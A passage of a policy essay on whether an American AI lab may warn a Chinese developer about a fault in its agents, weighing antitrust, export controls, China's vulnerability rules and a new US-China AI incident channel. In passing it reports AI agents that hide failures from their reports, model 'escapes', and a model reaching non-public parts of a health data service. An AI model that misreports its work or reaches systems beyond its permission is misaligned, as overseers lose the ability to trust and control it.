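Felstead examines four ways in which joint safety work could break the law: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. Restricting output is the most likely problem here. If the American laboratory and its French competitor agreed to keep their agents off the market until both had installed the fix, they would be restricting output, even if safety were their only motive, because customers would have fewer agents to choose from in the meantime. Yet Felstead recommends several kinds of cooperation that include agreeing to pause when a model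 crosses a safety threshold. Even offering to delay if the other company does might look to the Federal Trade Commission like an invitation to collude, whether or not the other company replied.

Felstead's main concern is that companies will avoid useful cooperation that a court would have allowed. He quotes Anthropic asking regulators in 2024 to clarify which kinds of safety coordination are allowed. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that such work can benefit consumers.

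Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new laws, modelled partly on existing arrangements for information sharing and joint research. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets research partners register with the government so that, if they lose an antitrust suit, they pay only the actual damages instead of triple. Another, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets competitors share signs of cyberattacks for defensive purposes without breaking antitrust law. Its original term ended in September 2025 and Congress then extended it only for short periods, which makes it an unreliable basis for a permanent system.

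The two agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI faults would probably reassure most lawyers that companies can share warnings, without a new law. The agencies could say that companies may describe a hazard and how to test for it as long as they leave out prices, customers and launch plans. A joint pause is much closer to the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent, so companies would want legislation, or at least formal advice on their specific plan.

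Neither remedy would affect export controls. Even if Congress exempted every exchange of safety findings from antitrust law, sending a fix to Zhipu would still require a licence.

### What Chinese companies may tell Americans

Three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software vulnerabilities in July 2021, which took effect that September. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must also tell that supplier. The rules encourage, but do not require, people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the ministry.

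The same rules forbid sharing information about undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals, except the company that makes the product. If Zhipu found an exploitable flaw in an American agent, it could warn the American developer. It could not privately warn the developer's American competitors that their agents might have the same flaw, unless their products actually had it.

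Alibaba's experience shows why a Chinese company might hesitate anyway. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used by a vast number of servers. He followed standard security practice and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. According to Reuters, the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

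If an American laboratory tells a Chinese company about a flaw that attackers can exploit, the two-day rule may require the company to report it to the government. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how reports to the ministry can reach organisations connected to China's main civilian intelligence service.

It is less clear whether the rules cover the hidden-failure fault. They were written for security vulnerabilities in hardware and software, and an agent that leaves failures out of its reports doesn't give an intruder access. A Chinese company might still report the fault as a precaution.

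China's export controls may soon apply as well. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that the ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

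A Chinese laboratory with a detailed fix for agents might therefore have to notify its government before sending it to an American company. Publishing the fix first should avoid China's draft controls, as it does the American ones.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

One government could warn another without a company having to work out what these rules allow. American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 discussing how to send such a warning.

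When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, their delegations discussed AI guardrails. Lawder reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state "bad actors". Accounts differ on how much the two sides settled. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that they agreed to new talks on AI safety but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the two countries discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

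Officials argued about distillation in July, and on 21 July Reuters reported that formal talks would take place in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relays that report, calls the talks the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, apparently not counting the July exchanges.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), they kept chip export controls out of the talks. That probably made other subjects easier to discuss.

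One such incident had already come close to causing a crisis. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that in the spring American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials realised a chatbot had produced at least part of the report.

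Six days after the New York meeting, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), it sets up a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI, and promises a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet beside the Chinese version, which is almost identical except that it says "AI". Neither version uses the word "hotline", although journalists soon did. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also planned a separate agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces.

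### What the channel covers so far

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel is for incidents involving the sender's own models. Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in control of them. China's public summary didn't mention those other subjects.

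A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert. The article describes a recent incident that would test any threshold. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. An American official could reasonably think this was none of China's business, while a Chinese official might want to know that the model could do it.

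Chinese scholars had asked for these details before the September summit. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests naming the responsible departments, agreeing on which incidents require notification and holding regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact.

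The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported one concrete result, an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, and Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next round of the AI dialogue was due that month, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

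A working channel can also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and couldn't. Sun thinks an AI channel could still work without much trust, because both countries only have to accept that they share some weaknesses. He is probably right about setting up the channel, but getting someone in Beijing to answer during a crisis and believe what they hear may take more trust.

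Companies have no announced role in any of this. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, wonders whether the governments will use the channel effectively, and the article lists the lack of private-sector involvement as a key weakness. This omission is strange because companies run the models and usually learn of a failure first. The summer's escapes involved systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). A company that doesn't know which official to call can't send a warning through a channel between two governments.

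### Is telling one's own government enough?

A laboratory worried about the law might report the fault to American officials and consider its duty done. That is usually enough, just as phoning the fire brigade is usually enough for someone who sees smoke coming from a neighbour's flat. But if the officials say they cannot pass the warning on, the laboratory should warn the foreign developer itself, as the caller should knock on the neighbour's door if no fire engine is available.

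The laboratory owes its warning to the people who will use the Chinese agents, so reporting to Washington is enough only if it is likely to protect them. That takes several steps. An American official has to pass on the report, a Chinese official has to accept it, and someone has to get it to the company before the release. If each step has a 70% chance of happening in time, the warning arrives with a probability of

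0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%.

These figures are invented, but real warnings do get lost. One about the agents' message board didn't get from a team at OpenAI to the company's leaders. If a direct message had an 80% chance of reaching an engineer who could act on it, also sending the report to officials would raise the chance of the warning getting through to 87%, assuming the two routes were independent. The report therefore helps a little, but it is a poor substitute for the direct message.

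Officials could also have good reasons for silence. They might know that the Chinese navy uses the company's agents to identify ships, which the laboratory cannot find out. Unlike the laboratory, they also answer to voters for American foreign policy. The laboratory therefore has strong reason to consult them before sending anything sensitive and to take their reasons seriously, but much less reason to treat an unanswered email as a decision, since most likely nobody has read it.

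The government may also want to exploit the flaw. American agencies have a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks with China on AI help the United States understand Chinese weaknesses and perhaps "how to exploit" them. If the laboratory reported the web-page flaw and an agency kept it secret in order to spy on Chinese businesses, the report would have left those businesses' customers worse off. The laboratory couldn't then claim that telling the government had met its duty to them.

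A sensible compromise is to give the government a deadline. With six weeks to go, the laboratory could tell officials on Monday that it plans to warn the company the following Monday, and ask for any objection in writing. If officials object and explain why, the laboratory should weigh their reason against the harm to users. If they lawfully forbid the message, the laboratory should normally obey, and officials then bear much of the responsibility for what follows. If they don't reply, the laboratory still has five weeks to warn the company by any method the law allows.

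The same standard applies in China. A Chinese company that reports a flaw in an American agent to the ministry has followed the 2021 rules, but the agent's American users are no safer until someone tells the developer. The rules allow the company to do that itself.

### The hidden-failure case under these rules

The American laboratory could send four things. The table shows how American export law likely applies to each if the Chinese company is not on the Entity List, if it is, and if the laboratory publishes the item instead.

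| Item | Private message, unlisted company | Private message, listed company | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Test | Probably lawful | Probably needs a licence | Lawful |
| Fix | Probably lawful | Needs a licence | Lawful |
| Internal evidence | May need a licence if it reveals controlled technology, such as chip designs | Needs a licence | Lawful if the laboratory owns it and it is unclassified, but gives away trade secrets |

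If the company is unlisted, the laboratory can send the warning and the test straight away. The laboratory's lawyers should check that the test reveals nothing about advanced chips and that the company doesn't work for Chinese military intelligence, which would trigger other restrictions. The message should leave out the laboratory's launch plans and any offer of a joint delay.

If the company is listed, the laboratory should publish the warning and the test on its website and send the company a link. The company would lose the chance to fix the problem privately and avoid embarrassment, but there is no attacker from whom the problem must be kept secret. The accounting startup, the French competitor and the freight startup that nobody knew about would get the same information on the same day.

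The laboratory can publish the fix as well, if it only makes agents report honestly. If the fix also made agents far more capable, publishing it would let every developer in the world make the same gain. To lawfully give it to the listed company alone, the laboratory would have to apply for a licence, which the Commerce Department would have good reason to refuse.

The new government channel would be of little use here because it is meant for serious incidents involving the sender's own models. This fault is in someone else's agents and hasn't yet hurt anyone. American officials could still choose to mention it to their Chinese counterparts, who could order the company to postpone its release. If the company ignored the laboratory's message, it would be worth asking the American officials to do so.
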